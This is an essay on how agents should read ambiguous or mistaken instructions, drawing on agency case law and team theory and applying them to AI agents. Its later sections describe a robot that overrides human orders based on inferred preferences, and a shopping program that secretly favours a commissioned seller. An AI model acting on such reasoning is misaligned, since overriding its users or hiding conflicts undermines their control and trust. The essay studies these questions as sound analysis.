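If she had instead written to forbid a kind of purchase he had been free to make, and he made one before the letter arrived, he would have acted with authority. Between a principal and her agent, a withdrawal of authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. He goes by the latest wish that has reached him, whether it widens his powers or narrows them.

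This is strong legal support for limiting the agent's duty to recoverable intent, although the rule concerns what he may do, not what he must do. That distinction seems to make little difference here, because under section 8.09 the agent breaches his duty by acting without authority. He therefore cannot also have had a duty to buy the mare because of a letter he had not received. Similarly, if the housekeeper has given the servant an order for shin that he plainly understands, he has no authority to buy oxtail instead because she secretly wants it.

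### An order for sugar

The late letter is an easy case because the agent had no evidence at all. More often, the evidence supports two conclusions. The leading English case began in July 1864, when Joseph Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to Ireland, Fraser & Co., commission merchants in Mauritius. He thought a poor beet harvest might make cane sugar worth importing. He told them they could ship him 500 tons, at no more than 26s. 9d. a hundredweight including freight and insurance, and that 50 tons more or less was "of no moment" if it helped them get a suitable vessel.

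The firm could find only about 400 tons within the price. It bought them from several sellers and shipped them, but Livingston refused to take them. He read his order as a request for a single cargo of 500 tons, give or take fifty, so 400 was too little. The firm thought he had set a target and a maximum price, and left it to get as near to the target as the market allowed. The fifty tons sound like a margin of error, which would make 450 the minimum and supports Livingston's reading. But he tied the margin to finding a ship and did not say what to do if the island had too little sugar within the price, which supports the firm's.

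The Exchequer Chamber, an appeal court, sided with Livingston. In April 1872, the House of Lords reversed that decision in *Ireland v. Livingston* and held that the firm had properly carried out the order. If an order can fairly be read in two ways and the agent honestly acts on one reading, the principal cannot disown the result by showing that he meant the other. Livingston therefore had to pay for the sugar even if he had intended a minimum of 450 tons and the firm had misunderstood him.

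In an earlier case, from 1851, the court took a rather broad view of what counts as a fair reading. A principal told his agent to sell goods at a price that would realise 15s. a ton, "net cash". The agent sold them at 15s. 6d. with two months' credit. The court accepted that the instruction might mean either 15s. in hand or a price that would come to 15s. once the buyer had paid and the seller had allowed for interest.

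An agent must, however, keep to clear limits. An agent who undertook to sell stock when the price reached 85 "or over" had to sell at 85, and could not wait in the hope of 90. LawLibrary summarises a South African case of 1880 in which a firm told its brokers to sell no more than 1,000 sacks of meal, at no less than 27s. a sack. The brokers sold 1,500 sacks at 26s. 6d. The buyers sued the firm and lost. Nobody could honestly read an order to sell at most 1,000 sacks as permission to sell 1,500, and the brokers' previous sales for the firm did not give them a general power to bind it.

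Bouck's Colorado case is a harder example, because anyone who did the sums could have found the principal's meaning. A Wyoming savings association was lending $3,000 on a property in Colorado, and its local agent, B. T. Smith, was to use part of the money to clear the unpaid taxes and charges. In September 1931 the association sent a cheque for $551.60 and wrote that it should pay the city improvement taxes in full and $114.90 of delinquent taxes. Smith found that redeeming the property from a tax sale meant paying the following years' taxes too, $421.72 in all. He paid that, then used what remained to pay only the current instalments for street paving and a storm sewer, spending $557.96 altogether. The borrowers defaulted, and the association foreclosed and sued Smith and his company for not paying off the paving and sewer charges in full.

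The trial judge directed the jury to find for the association. The Supreme Court of Colorado reversed, holding that the instructions were ambiguous and that Smith's reading of them was reasonable. Months earlier, Smith had written that he would pay the special assessments falling due during 1931, and the association had never corrected him. Paying off future instalments in advance would also have been unusual in Colorado.

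Bouck added that it would be a "violent presumption" to suppose that the association thought $551.60 could clear everything. Yet the loan application listed $345.84 still owing for the paving and $90.86 for the sewer, which with the $114.90 in delinquent taxes comes to exactly $551.60. The association very probably did think the sum would clear everything, having forgotten that the tax bill had grown since the tax sale. A careful agent could have seen from the figures that this was what it wanted, and would also have seen that the cheque was about $300 short. The decision still seems right, but a better reason for it is that Smith's letters told the association what he was going to do and gave it half a year to object. Whether he should also have pointed out the shortfall depends on when agents ought to ask.

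### Who pays for a misreading

If Livingston had won, the firm in Mauritius would have been left with 400 tons of sugar it had bought for someone else. If the Lords had released both Livingston and the firm, the loss might have fallen on the planters who sold the sugar. In *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (2001) asks when an agent's contract should bind a principal who would immediately want to disavow it. His answer, borrowed from the economics of accidents, is that the loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the person who could have prevented it most cheaply.

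Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose that one in ten orders as vague as Livingston's goes wrong, and that each failure costs £500. The expected loss is £50 an order. The principal can prevent the mistake by adding a sentence, which costs him £1 in time and trouble. The agent can prevent it by writing home and waiting for an answer, which costs him £30 because the sugar will have gone by then. Since both precautions cost less than £50, whichever party bears the loss will take his own precaution. Putting the loss on the principal therefore prevents the same mistake for £29 less.

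The meal brokers' case has the opposite result because their principal had already written down the number of sacks and the lowest price, and they could have avoided the trouble by reading them. Ambiguity matters in this analysis because it shows which side could more easily have prevented the trouble.

The rule may matter less between principal and agent than it seems to, because they can agree in advance on a different arrangement. If the law put the cost of ambiguous orders on commission merchants, they would charge more, and clients who wrote clearly would pay for those who didn't. A third party who deals with the agent is in a harder position, because he usually has no say in how the instructions are worded and never sees them.

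In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, a Ceylon case of 1921, a London merchant named Samuel Weiss telegraphed his agent in the East, Gordon Bonas, and asked him to get a seller to renew an expired offer of coconut oil. Bonas thought he was also meant to accept the renewed offer, and he did. The court held Weiss to the contract because Bonas had fairly and honestly adopted one of two possible meanings of his instructions. The seller could therefore rely on Bonas's authority, as Bonas himself could have.

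Chief Justice Bertram did not think highly of Bonas and disbelieved part of his story in a dispute over a cargo of bristle fibre. But Weiss had described Bonas's office to the seller as "our Madras house", and Bonas used notepaper headed with the name of Weiss's firm. To decide how far Weiss had held Bonas out as his agent, the court asked whether a reasonable businessman in the seller's position would have felt justified in relying on Bonas's word. This is the doctrine of apparent authority. Under it, DeMott explains, a principal's private restriction on an agent has no effect against a third party to whom the principal has conveyed something different. By Rasmusen's reasoning, Weiss could have added "but do not accept" to his telegram far more easily than a seller in Colombo could have found out what Weiss had told Bonas.

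The published version of Rasmusen's paper (2004) extends the analysis to contracts in which the third party does not know that he is dealing with an agent. The agent's agreement still binds the principal. A stallholder who sells meat to the servant, thinking the servant is buying his own dinner, can claim the price from the housekeeper once he finds out about her. She picked the servant and told him what to buy, so she was better placed than the stallholder to prevent a mistake.

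The principle doesn't always give such a clear answer. In *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), Judge McAdam considered an ambiguity that the agents themselves had written. New York ship brokers cabled a shipowner in London with terms for carrying an oil cargo to India, at 25 cents a case to Bombay and then "sufficient cargo ballasting Calcutta 21 half". He accepted. The brokers meant that at least enough cargo would stay on board after Bombay to keep the ship steady, which would save him from buying ballast. The shipowner thought that only enough for ballast, about 25,000 cases, would go on to Calcutta at the lower rate, and he claimed about $2,655 for the difference.

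McAdam said that the brokers would plainly have been safe if the ambiguous words had been the owner's, and cited *Ireland v. Livingston*. The owner argued that the rule should therefore be reversed when the words were the agents' own. Rasmusen's least-cost avoider principle appears to favour him, since the brokers could have prevented the dispute with two or three more words in the cable. McAdam still found for the brokers, partly because the owner had allowed them to combine the two ports and had not refused the discretion they asked for, but he admitted that the question was close. One could defend the result under the principle by saying that an experienced shipowner could have queried the phrase as easily as the brokers could have improved it, but then the principle would favour neither side.

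### Which of the principal's wishes?

A principal's earlier and later wishes can also conflict. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask. Parfit suggests that she might see her promise as made to the young man, so that the middle-aged man cannot release her from it.

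An agent cannot look at it that way. If the nobleman had simply appointed his wife as his agent to hand over the land, and told her to ignore anything he said later, he could still have stopped her by telling her not to do it. As DeMott explains, a principal keeps the power to issue new instructions even if he has agreed by contract not to use it. The agent might have a claim against him for breaking that agreement, but she could not ignore the new instructions.

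DeMott traces this power to the agent's ability to create legal obligations for the principal. An agent who can sign away the principal's estates is dangerous if he cannot stop her. A simpler reason is that the agent works for the principal as he is now, since only his present self can direct her, even if she thinks he was a better man at twenty-five.

The nobleman could bind his later self by using another legal form. If he put the land in an irrevocable trust for the peasants, the trustee would have to follow the terms of the trust, because neither the person who set up a trust nor its beneficiaries control the trustee except as those terms provide. If he signed a contract to transfer the land, regret alone would not release him, because the other party would have rights of its own. A will would not bind him, because he could rewrite it until he died.

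The forms can be mixed, and then a person's duties depend on the capacity in which they are acting. An auction house that sells a painting is the owner's agent, but their agreement may entitle it to consult experts about the painting even if the owner objects. A stockbroker who lends a client money to buy shares may be entitled to sell them if their value falls too far, whatever the client wants. DeMott treats these as contractual rights that lie outside the agent's fiduciary duty. The parties can exclude matters from the scope of an agency, but they cannot create an agency that carries no fiduciary duty.

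When a principal changes her mind, her earlier wishes no longer bind the agent, but they are still evidence of what she wants now. If the housekeeper tells her servant to forget about shin and "get something nicer", his memory of what she has enjoyed is still the best guide to what she means by "nicer".

### Applying the rules to software

Strictly speaking, none of these rules applies to an AI system as an agent. A comment in the *Restatement (Third)* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which cannot be principals or agents. Writers on AI have borrowed the rules anyway, because a person who asks a program to book a trip or buy a kettle leaves out as much as the housekeeper did.

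*AI Agents and the Law* (2025), by computer scientist Mark Riedl and law professor Deven Desai, compares the law of implied authority to what AI researchers call value alignment. This is the problem of building a system that does what people want even when they have specified it imperfectly. Riedl and Desai find that the two fields broadly agree that an agent should do what the principal desires and no more, and that the principal isn't expected to spell all of it out.

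They find less agreement about loyalty and third parties, which are central to agency law but which computer scientists have considered much less. Suppose a shopping program correctly infers what sort of kettle its user would like, then picks the seller that pays the program's developer a commission. The user gets a suitable kettle and may never learn that the program passed over a cheaper one. The jockey had the same conflict, and the law required him to tell the owner about the money. Getting better at guessing what people want would not by itself solve this, since the program had already guessed correctly. The seller also needs to know whether the user will honour an order the program placed after misreading the request.

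The law professor Noam Kolt also finds agency law useful for identifying problems. *Governing AI Agents* (2026) discusses what the agent knows that the principal does not, how much discretion the agent has, and whose interests it serves. Kolt is much more doubtful about the usual remedies. Principals control human agents by paying them for good results, monitoring them and suing them when they misbehave. These methods may work poorly on AI systems that make decisions people cannot interpret and that act too fast, and in too many places at once, for anyone to supervise. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents visible to those who oversee them and to settle who is liable for what they do.

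The analogy is weakest on liability. The brokers who sold 1,500 sacks of meal could have lost their business, which gave them a reason to read their instructions properly. A program has no money to pay for its misreadings, so the loss has to fall on the user, the developer or whoever dealt with the program. Rasmusen's question about the cheapest precaution still applies to each of them. The user could write a fuller request, the developer could make the program check before it spends large sums, and the seller could ask for confirmation of an odd order.

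## What should a loyal agent do when unsure what was meant?

An agent who wants exactly what the principal wants can still deliver the wrong thing. The merchants in Mauritius acted honestly but bought sugar that Livingston refused. In the 1950s the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to study what they called teams, organisations whose members all have the same goal, so disloyalty is never the problem.

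### One goal, different information

Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Team theory therefore lies between the theory of one person choosing under uncertainty and the theory of games, where the players' interests can conflict. A team in this sense has no incentive problem, as Groves noted in *Incentives in Teams* (1973), but employees far down a large organisation may well have their own goals, particularly if its leaders cannot watch what they do.

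The housekeeper and her servant are a team if he wants only what she wants. She knows who is coming to dinner, and he knows what the butcher has. In team theory, as Garicano and Prat (2011) describe it in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, each member receives a signal, meaning partial information about the state of the world, and follows a decision rule, which assigns an action to every signal he might receive. The servant's signal is the written order and whatever he sees at the market. His rule could be to buy the number of pounds in the order, or to buy that number unless it is more than the pot will hold.

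In each possible state of the world, the members get certain signals, their rules determine what they do, and their actions lead to a better or worse result. The best rules are those with the highest average result across all states, with likelier states given more weight. To compare two ways of sharing information, one finds the highest average achievable under each and subtracts what it costs to run.

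Extra information can never lower the best average payoff a team can achieve, because a member who receives it can ignore it. Garicano and Prat point out that this often fails when people have conflicting aims. They also explain a test that Marschak and Radner called person-by-person optimality, which a team's rules pass if no member can improve the result by changing only his own rule. The best possible rules always pass. If the payoff is a smooth function with a single peak, any rules that pass are also the best possible, which makes the best rules much easier to find. Otherwise a team can settle on rules that pass, although everyone would do better if they all changed together.

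### An order that is slightly wrong

Suppose the household eats an average of ten pounds of meat a week. The amount the housekeeper wants each week varies around ten with a variance of 4, so it is typically about two pounds above or below. She writes the amount on a note in a hurry, which adds an error with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The harm from a wrong purchase is the square of the difference between what the servant bought and what the housekeeper wanted, so missing by two pounds is four times as bad as missing by one.

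If the servant ignores the notes and always buys ten pounds, he misses by the difference between what she wants and the average, and his average loss is 4. If he buys exactly what she writes, he misses only by the error in her note, and his average loss is 1.

He can do better than either. When the note says fourteen, some of the extra four pounds is probably error, because an unusually high number is more likely than not to be too high. He should therefore buy somewhat less than fourteen. Let *k* be the share of the difference from ten that he acts on. He then fails to follow a share 1 − *k* of the real change in what she wants, and he wrongly follows a share *k* of her error. Her errors have nothing to do with her wishes, so the two average squares simply add up:

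average loss = 4(1 − *k*)² + *k*²

| Weight on the order (*k*) | Loss from wishes he doesn't follow | Loss from errors he follows | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 1 (obeys it literally) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The loss is smallest at *k* = 0.8, where its slope, −8(1 − *k*) + 2*k*, is zero. The best weight is always the variance of her wishes divided by the sum of the two variances, here 4/(4 + 1). When the note reads fourteen, he should buy 13.2 pounds.

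The 0.8 that he still loses on average is his residual uncertainty, and it corresponds to a typical miss of about nine-tenths of a pound. He could reduce it only with more evidence, not by being more devoted to the housekeeper or thinking harder about the same note. If she blamed him for the 0.8, she would be blaming him for not knowing something he had no way to find out.

A servant who gives the order a weight of only 0.5 loses 1.25, more than he would lose by doing exactly as he is told. He is loyal but trusts her notes too little, since a weight of 0.5 would be right if her errors had a variance of 4. Any weight below 0.6 leads to a larger loss than literal obedience. The best possible inference reduces the loss from obedience by just 0.2, whereas too much distrust can increase it by up to 3, so a servant who is unsure of his judgment should probably stay close to the note.

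The right weight also depends on how well the servant knows her. A new servant has no idea whether this household eats two pounds a week or twenty. If his guess before reading the note has a variance of 99, he should give the note a weight of 0.99 and buy almost exactly what it says. The old servant may correct her orders a little because he knows what she usually wants, but a new one making the same correction would be guessing.

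### What the example leaves out

The example assumes the servant knows both variances. A real servant has to estimate them from past orders and complaints, and he may do it badly. The example also treats buying too much meat as just as bad as buying too little. If running out in front of guests is worse than having leftovers, he should buy more than 13.2 pounds.

If her wishes and errors are both normally distributed, acting on a fixed share of the difference between her order and her usual one is better than any other rule. Radner proved this for teams in general, and *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints* (2015) restates the proof. With other kinds of error, this rule can go badly wrong. Suppose she sometimes adds an extra zero by accident and writes "100". A servant who acted on 0.8 of the difference would buy 82 pounds of meat, when he should suspect a slip and buy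 about ten.

The arithmetic is simple partly because what the servant buys doesn't affect what anybody else knows. *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* (2012) recalls that researchers once expected that teams, too, could estimate the unknown quantity first and then act as if the estimate were certain. This shortcut is unreliable when one member's action changes what another can learn. For example, the housekeeper might notice that the servant always buys a bit less than she writes when she asks for a lot, and start writing larger numbers to compensate. Her notes would then no longer mean what they used to, and a weight of 0.8 would be wrong.

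### When a question is worth its cost

If the servant can go back and ask, and the answer tells him exactly what she wants, his loss falls from 0.8 to zero. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.8 to the team, and he should ask if the time and trouble for both of them amount to less than that. Asking is worth 1 for a servant who would otherwise obey literally, and 1.25 for the distrustful servant.

Her answer may be no more accurate than her note. If she thinks again and gives a second number with an independent error of the same variance, he can average the two, which halves the error variance to 0.5. His remaining loss is 4 × 0.5/4.5, or about 0.44, so asking reduces it by only 0.36. If she repeats the number because she has miscounted the guests, asking doesn't reduce his loss at all. It may be better to ask her who is coming than whether she really meant fourteen.

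Answers also take time. Marschak and Radner studied the trade-off between timely and complete information, according to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026). Suppose the servant cannot get an answer until tomorrow, and by the time he has bought the meat, her needs will have shifted again by an amount with variance 1. Acting on a perfect but day-old answer would then give an average loss of 1, compared with 0.8 if he had guessed today.

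As long as everything follows the bell curve, it makes no difference which orders the servant asks about, since he is left with the same 0.8 whether the number on the note is eleven or seventeen. Once slips like the extra nought are possible, a very odd order is worth checking, because he can tell that something has gone wrong but not what the housekeeper wanted. Garicano and Prat describe a similar arrangement from Marschak and Radner's book, in which team members usually act separately but hold an emergency conference, at a fixed cost, whenever one of them sees something sufficiently abnormal. The problem is then to decide what counts as abnormal, because the housekeeper gains little by delegating the shopping if the servant asks about every order.

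### A bank that did not ask

English judges came to a similar view of when an agent should ask. The usual authority is the Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), about a cargo of cloves sold from Singapore to buyers in India. Punjab and Sind Bank had issued a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The buyers then heard that the ship and the cloves were lost and got an Indian court to stop the payment, and European Asian Bank sued in England.

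Lord Justice Robert Goff used the case to limit the rule that an agent may act on any fair reading of an ambiguous order. He accepted that an agent will expect to act on instructions straight away. But he added, cautiously, that if the ambiguity is plain on the face of the document, it "may well be right" for the agent to have it cleared up first, "if time permits", especially given modern communications. Such a duty would hardly have helped Livingston, since the merchants in Mauritius could not wait for a reply from Liverpool while other people bought the sugar.

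Eighteen years later, in *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris* (2001), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied Goff's remark to a bank that had plenty of time. The Dubai branch of Crédit Agricole Indosuez had issued a letter of credit for up to $1,333,600 in favour of Amerorient, a Singapore company, and Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) in Singapore was to confirm it. Under a deferred payment credit, the seller waits until a fixed date for the money. Under a negotiation credit, a second bank may buy the seller's documents early, and if it acts in good faith, the issuing bank must repay it even if the seller committed fraud. This letter mixed up the two, promising payment 180 days "from the date of negotiation by deferred payment".

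On 26 March 1999 BNP told the Dubai bank that it had confirmed the credit, and on the same day it paid Amerorient $1,333,466.64 for the documents. In May the Dubai bank discovered that Amerorient and its supposed customer were conspiring to defraud banks, and it refused to pay. BNP argued that, if the letter was ambiguous, its reading was at least reasonable. The court said the ambiguity was so obvious that any reasonable banker acting as an agent would have asked, and it blamed BNP for "undue haste". In the English case, by contrast, the bank told the issuing bank that it wished to buy the documents and waited for a reply before buying them.

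The Singapore judges had other grounds for their decision. They thought BNP had probably known all along that this was a deferred payment credit, and they assumed only for the sake of argument that BNP was an agent for this purpose. Still, the arithmetic supports their decision. If a telex had cost BNP $100 in fees and delay, it was worth sending if the chance of a misreading losing the whole sum was more than about 1 in 13,000.

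B. T. Smith, the Colorado loan agent whose cheque was about $300 too small, is a less obvious case. The ambiguity in the letter he received appeared only when he compared it with the tax bill. But he should have written to Wyoming to ask what was meant, since that would have cost him only a stamp.

### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

A duty to ask about obvious ambiguities does not help when an order seems clear to both sides but means different things to them. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over the no-fly zone in northern Iraq and killed everyone aboard. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, retell the story from Scott Snook's study of the accident. To the Air Force, "aircraft" included helicopters, but Army pilots took it to exclude them, and neither had any reason to ask what the word meant. The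 Army pilots therefore did not think they were breaking the rules on where aircraft could fly, and the fighter pilots did not expect to meet American helicopters there. The two services also understood an abbreviation for part of the zone in opposite ways.

Crémer and colleagues treat an organisation's vocabulary as something it can design. In their model, a salesman listens to a customer and describes the problem to an engineer in one word. The two can learn only a limited number of words, so some words have to cover several problems. The more problems a word covers, the longer the engineer takes to work out which one the customer has. They prove that the best vocabulary has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

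Suppose the housekeeper wants shin 60 per cent of the time, oxtail 20 per cent and brisket 20 per cent, and she and the servant can use only two words for them. The servant spends one unit of effort for each cut a word could mean. If "soupmeat" means shin and "something different" means either of the others, the average effort per order is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2, or 1.4. If one word means oxtail and the other means shin or brisket, the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2, or 1.8. This is one reason "soupmeat" can have such a specific meaning in one household and so little meaning outside it.

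Suppose the household has to work with neighbours who want oxtail 60 per cent of the time and each of the other two cuts 20 per cent. With separate vocabularies, each household averages 1.4 per order. With a common one, the household whose favourite cut gets the precise word still averages 1.4, but the other averages 1.8, so the overall average rises to 1.6. A common language is worth having only if being able to send each other's servants shopping saves more than 0.2 per order. Crémer and colleagues find that groups of similarly skilled people should either share a vocabulary entirely or keep separate ones. If they keep separate ones, a manager who knows both can translate. The two services over Iraq were worse off than under either arrangement, because they used the same words with different meanings.

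An agent's own interests may also keep him from noticing that an order is unclear. DeMott's jockey, with a gambler's money at stake, may sincerely think his orders are clear and so not ask about them. Team theory does not cover this case because it assumes that team members want nothing for themselves. This risk is a good reason to require an agent to disclose a side payment, and not merely to ask when he is in doubt.

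### Monday or Tuesday

Sometimes an agent is unsure what was meant and has no way to find out. Greenawalt imagines a head of household who leaves her servant a note telling him to shop on Monday. He has to act before he can speak to her. They have usually shopped on Tuesday, and she often writes one day when she means another. If he were confident she had made a slip, he would probably go on Tuesday, but he puts the chance that she meant Tuesday at only 55 per cent. He cannot compromise between the two days, as he could if he were unsure how many pounds of meat to buy.

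Going on Tuesday would give the agent the best chance of doing what his principal meant, but Greenawalt thinks he might do better to go on Monday, as she wrote. She was responsible for stating the day correctly, and she will judge his choice afterwards. If he goes on Monday and she meant Tuesday, she will probably admit the mistake was hers. If he goes on Tuesday and she did mean Monday, he has to explain that he thought she had got it wrong, and people tend to underestimate how often they make mistakes and don't enjoy hearing about them.

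The odds determine how much worse a wrong correction must be than a wrong literal reading to justify keeping to the note. Let *C* be the harm from a wrong correction and *L* the harm from wrongly keeping to the words. Going on Monday has an expected harm of 0.55*L*, because there is a 55 per cent chance that she meant Tuesday. Going on Tuesday has an expected harm of 0.45*C*. He should therefore keep to the note if *C* is more than 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times *L*. Her annoyance could easily account for so small a difference. At 75 per cent confidence in the slip, a wrong correction would have to be three times as bad, and at 95 per cent, nineteen times. This argument for following the written word therefore works when the probabilities are close but weakens quickly as a slip becomes more likely.

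It matters whose costs these are. Suppose a late or early dinner costs the household 10 either way, and a wrong correction also causes 3 of annoyance. If his employer is annoyed, *C* is 13, the ratio is 1.3, and the servant should go on Monday. If the 3 is just his own dislike of a scolding, a loyal servant would leave it out and go on Tuesday. Greenawalt argues that servant and employer share an interest in staying on good terms, so playing safe does some good to both, but that if the matter is very important, the servant might serve her best by risking her anger. He also notes that somebody who will never deal with her again might reasonably make the opposite choice on the same odds.

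Arguably, the servant is still following her intent when he goes on Monday, since she may want her servants to take her at her word unless she has obviously slipped. Greenawalt accepts this as only part of the explanation. She may not realise how often she slips, or how much she resents correction, so the policy she would announce might not be the one that works best between them. Greenawalt leaves the servant some independent judgment here. He also mentions that the servant could treat a really doubtful note as if it had left the day open, and go on whichever day the meat is fresher.

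The order of the days may matter too, although Greenawalt doesn't discuss it. If the servant goes on Monday and learns that she meant Tuesday, he can go again the next day, but if he waits until Tuesday and learns that she meant Monday, it is too late. This gives him another reason to follow the note. If she had written Tuesday and he suspected that she meant Monday, it would have given him a reason to go early.

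### The wrong play

In Greenawalt's other example of a slip, a coach calls the wrong play and only Cheryl recognises the mistake. She can be far surer of it than the servant was about Tuesday, but Greenawalt still thinks she should run the play the others heard.

Suppose the play that the coach called works 30 per cent of the time if everyone runs it, the better one works 60 per cent of the time if everyone runs it, and neither works more than 5 per cent of the time if Cheryl runs one and the rest run the other. If her teammates are going to run the play they heard, she does better to run it too. Everyone running the called play is person-by-person optimal, because nobody can improve the team's chances by switching alone, even though the team would do better if everyone switched. However sure Cheryl is of what the coach wanted, she should switch only if she thinks there is more than about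 a 31 per cent chance that all the others have spotted the slip as well.

Greenawalt suggests that the coach can have an overriding intent that everybody run the same play, which here conflicts with her intent that they run the better one. Cheryl, at least, can recover both intents, but she can satisfy only the first, so in following the coach's words she need not be putting them above the coach's wishes.

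An agent who works with others may have to hold back even when there has been no slip. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Dessein and Santos in which each worker must adapt to local news while staying in step with colleagues who may not have heard it. Suppose the servant learns that the soup needs fourteen pounds of meat instead of the usual ten. He sends word to the cook, who is chopping the vegetables, but he can't tell whether the message arrives. If it doesn't, she will chop enough for ten. If a mismatch between meat and vegetables is as bad as a mismatch between the meat and what the housekeeper wants, he should buy a share of the extra four pounds equal to 1/(1 + the chance that the message fails). If the message always arrives, he buys fourteen pounds. If it arrives half the time he buys about 12.7, and if it never does he buys twelve, even though he knows the housekeeper wants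 fourteen.

Training people alike reduces the problem. Garicano and Prat cite Prat's 2002 result that when team members' actions have to fit together, the team does best if they all see the world the same way, because they will then at least make the same mistakes. They think this helps explain why armies give officers long shared training. When a team is searching for something new, it does better if its members make different mistakes instead.

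The need to coordinate can be a reason to depart from an instruction's words. Greenawalt imagines a team of eleven in which ten players understand an instruction properly but realise how the eleventh will misunderstand it. They have no time to correct him, so they adapt to what he is about to do. Greenawalt says this doesn't change the instruction's meaning to what the eleventh player thought it was. The other ten have departed from its terms so that the team can act together.

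## May an agent depart from a clear order because of what it infers?

Suppose the housekeeper orders shin and the servant knows what she means. She has made no slip, the butcher has plenty, and nobody else is acting on the same order. But the servant has watched her leave shin on her plate for a year, and he thinks oxtail would please her more. If he buys oxtail, he is acting on what he thinks she would prefer rather than interpreting her order.

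Greenawalt distinguishes departing from an instruction from disobeying it. A player who takes one of the easiest shots because she rightly sees that "Don't shoot" did not cover them departs from the words without disobeying. If she knows that the coach meant every shot, but shoots because a basket will help win the game, she disobeys, even though the coach also wants to win. Greenawalt notes that whether she has served the coach's objective depends on how broadly one describes it. A sure basket serves the objective of winning, but not the objective of keeping the ball as long as possible. Similarly, oxtail may serve the housekeeper's wish for a good dinner but not her wish for shin, so an agent who is free to choose the description can justify almost any departure.

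### A robot that corrects its orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, made a mathematical case for departing from orders. In each round of their model, a human orders an action and a robot then chooses which action to take. They share a reward, which depends on features of the action, such as taste and price, each multiplied by a weight. The weights stay the same in every round. The human knows them, but the robot has to infer them from her orders.

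The only mistake the human makes is sometimes ordering an action that isn't the best one. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(value/β), so she is more likely to order better actions but might order any of them. If β is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and if it is very large, she orders almost at random.

Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience by how often it follows orders, and its "autonomy advantage" by how much more reward it gets on average than if it had always obeyed. They prove that the best robot combines its prior beliefs with all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest expected reward. On average, this robot does at least as well in every round as an obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the human never errs. As it learns the reward weights, it ends up following only the orders that are right.

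In a simple version, the housekeeper always prefers one of two cuts of meat but orders it only three times in four. The servant starts with no idea which one she prefers. Each order for shin multiplies the odds that she prefers shin by three, and each order for oxtail divides them by three. If she has ordered shin nine times and today orders oxtail, the odds are 3⁸, or 6,561, to 1 that she prefers shin, so he brings shin. An obedient servant would bring the wrong cut one week in four, but this one will now almost never do so. The servant who bought 13.2 pounds when the note said fourteen used the same reasoning.

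The worse a principal is at giving orders, the more her agent eventually gains by correcting her. The agent also takes longer to learn what she likes, because careless orders are weaker evidence.

### When the agent has the wrong picture

The servant has assumed that only a fixed taste and random carelessness affect the housekeeper's orders. Suppose instead that her sister, who hates shin, comes to dinner one week in three, and that the housekeeper then wants oxtail. She still orders the right cut three times in four, so seven orders in twelve are for shin. The servant, who has not been told about the sister, eventually concludes that the housekeeper prefers shin and that every order for oxtail is a slip. He therefore always brings shin, which is wrong one week in three, while an obedient servant would be wrong only one week in four. If the sister came one week in five, he would still be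 wrong less often than an obedient servant.

Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations. A robot whose model left out features that the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many features in a robot's model rather than too few.

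The robot may also misjudge how careless the human is. If the servant thinks the housekeeper gets her order right only three times in five, the same ten orders give odds of about 26 to 1 on shin, so he still brings shin. But suppose the cook had told him beforehand that the housekeeper loved oxtail, and he had taken this as odds of 100 to 1 on oxtail. The orders would outweigh the cook's report at the housekeeper's true error rate but not at the rate he believes, so his misjudgment would change what he buys.

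A robot that ignores its prior beliefs and adopts whatever weights make the orders most likely behaves the same way whatever value of β it assumes. The theoretically optimal robot uses prior beliefs, so its behavior can change with β. With a mild restriction on the size of the weights, the simpler robot also follows the human's first order if any weights would make that order the best one.

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. If individual orders often make no sense to the robot, it has probably missed something she cares about. In their simulation, a robot obeyed for ten rounds, checked for such orders, and kept obeying if it found too many. It did better than a robot without the check when its model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't. The check would not have helped the servant, though, because an order for oxtail makes sense by itself. Milli and colleagues conclude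 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

Later work has cast doubt on the assumption about mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of the results. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong model of how people choose almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that, where actions vary continuously, even tiny errors in the model can produce almost unlimited errors in the inferred preferences. The exponential formula identifies the best actions in the long run only if people take the best action more often than any other. It fails for a housekeeper who prefers oxtail but orders shin nine weeks in ten from habit, because no level of random carelessness would produce that pattern. Milli and colleagues'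 protection covers how careless she is, but not this kind of mistake.

Other work studies agents that depart from orders because they know facts the principal doesn't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog and its handler. The handler proposes a step and the dog obeys or refuses. The handler can recognise steps that reach the goal but, unlike the dog, can't tell harmful steps from merely unhelpful ones. The dog gains a point for refusing a harmful step and loses one for refusing a safe step or allowing a harmful one. Its best strategy is to refuse harmful steps and obey all others. If a safe route to the goal exists, the pair will reach the goal when both play optimally.

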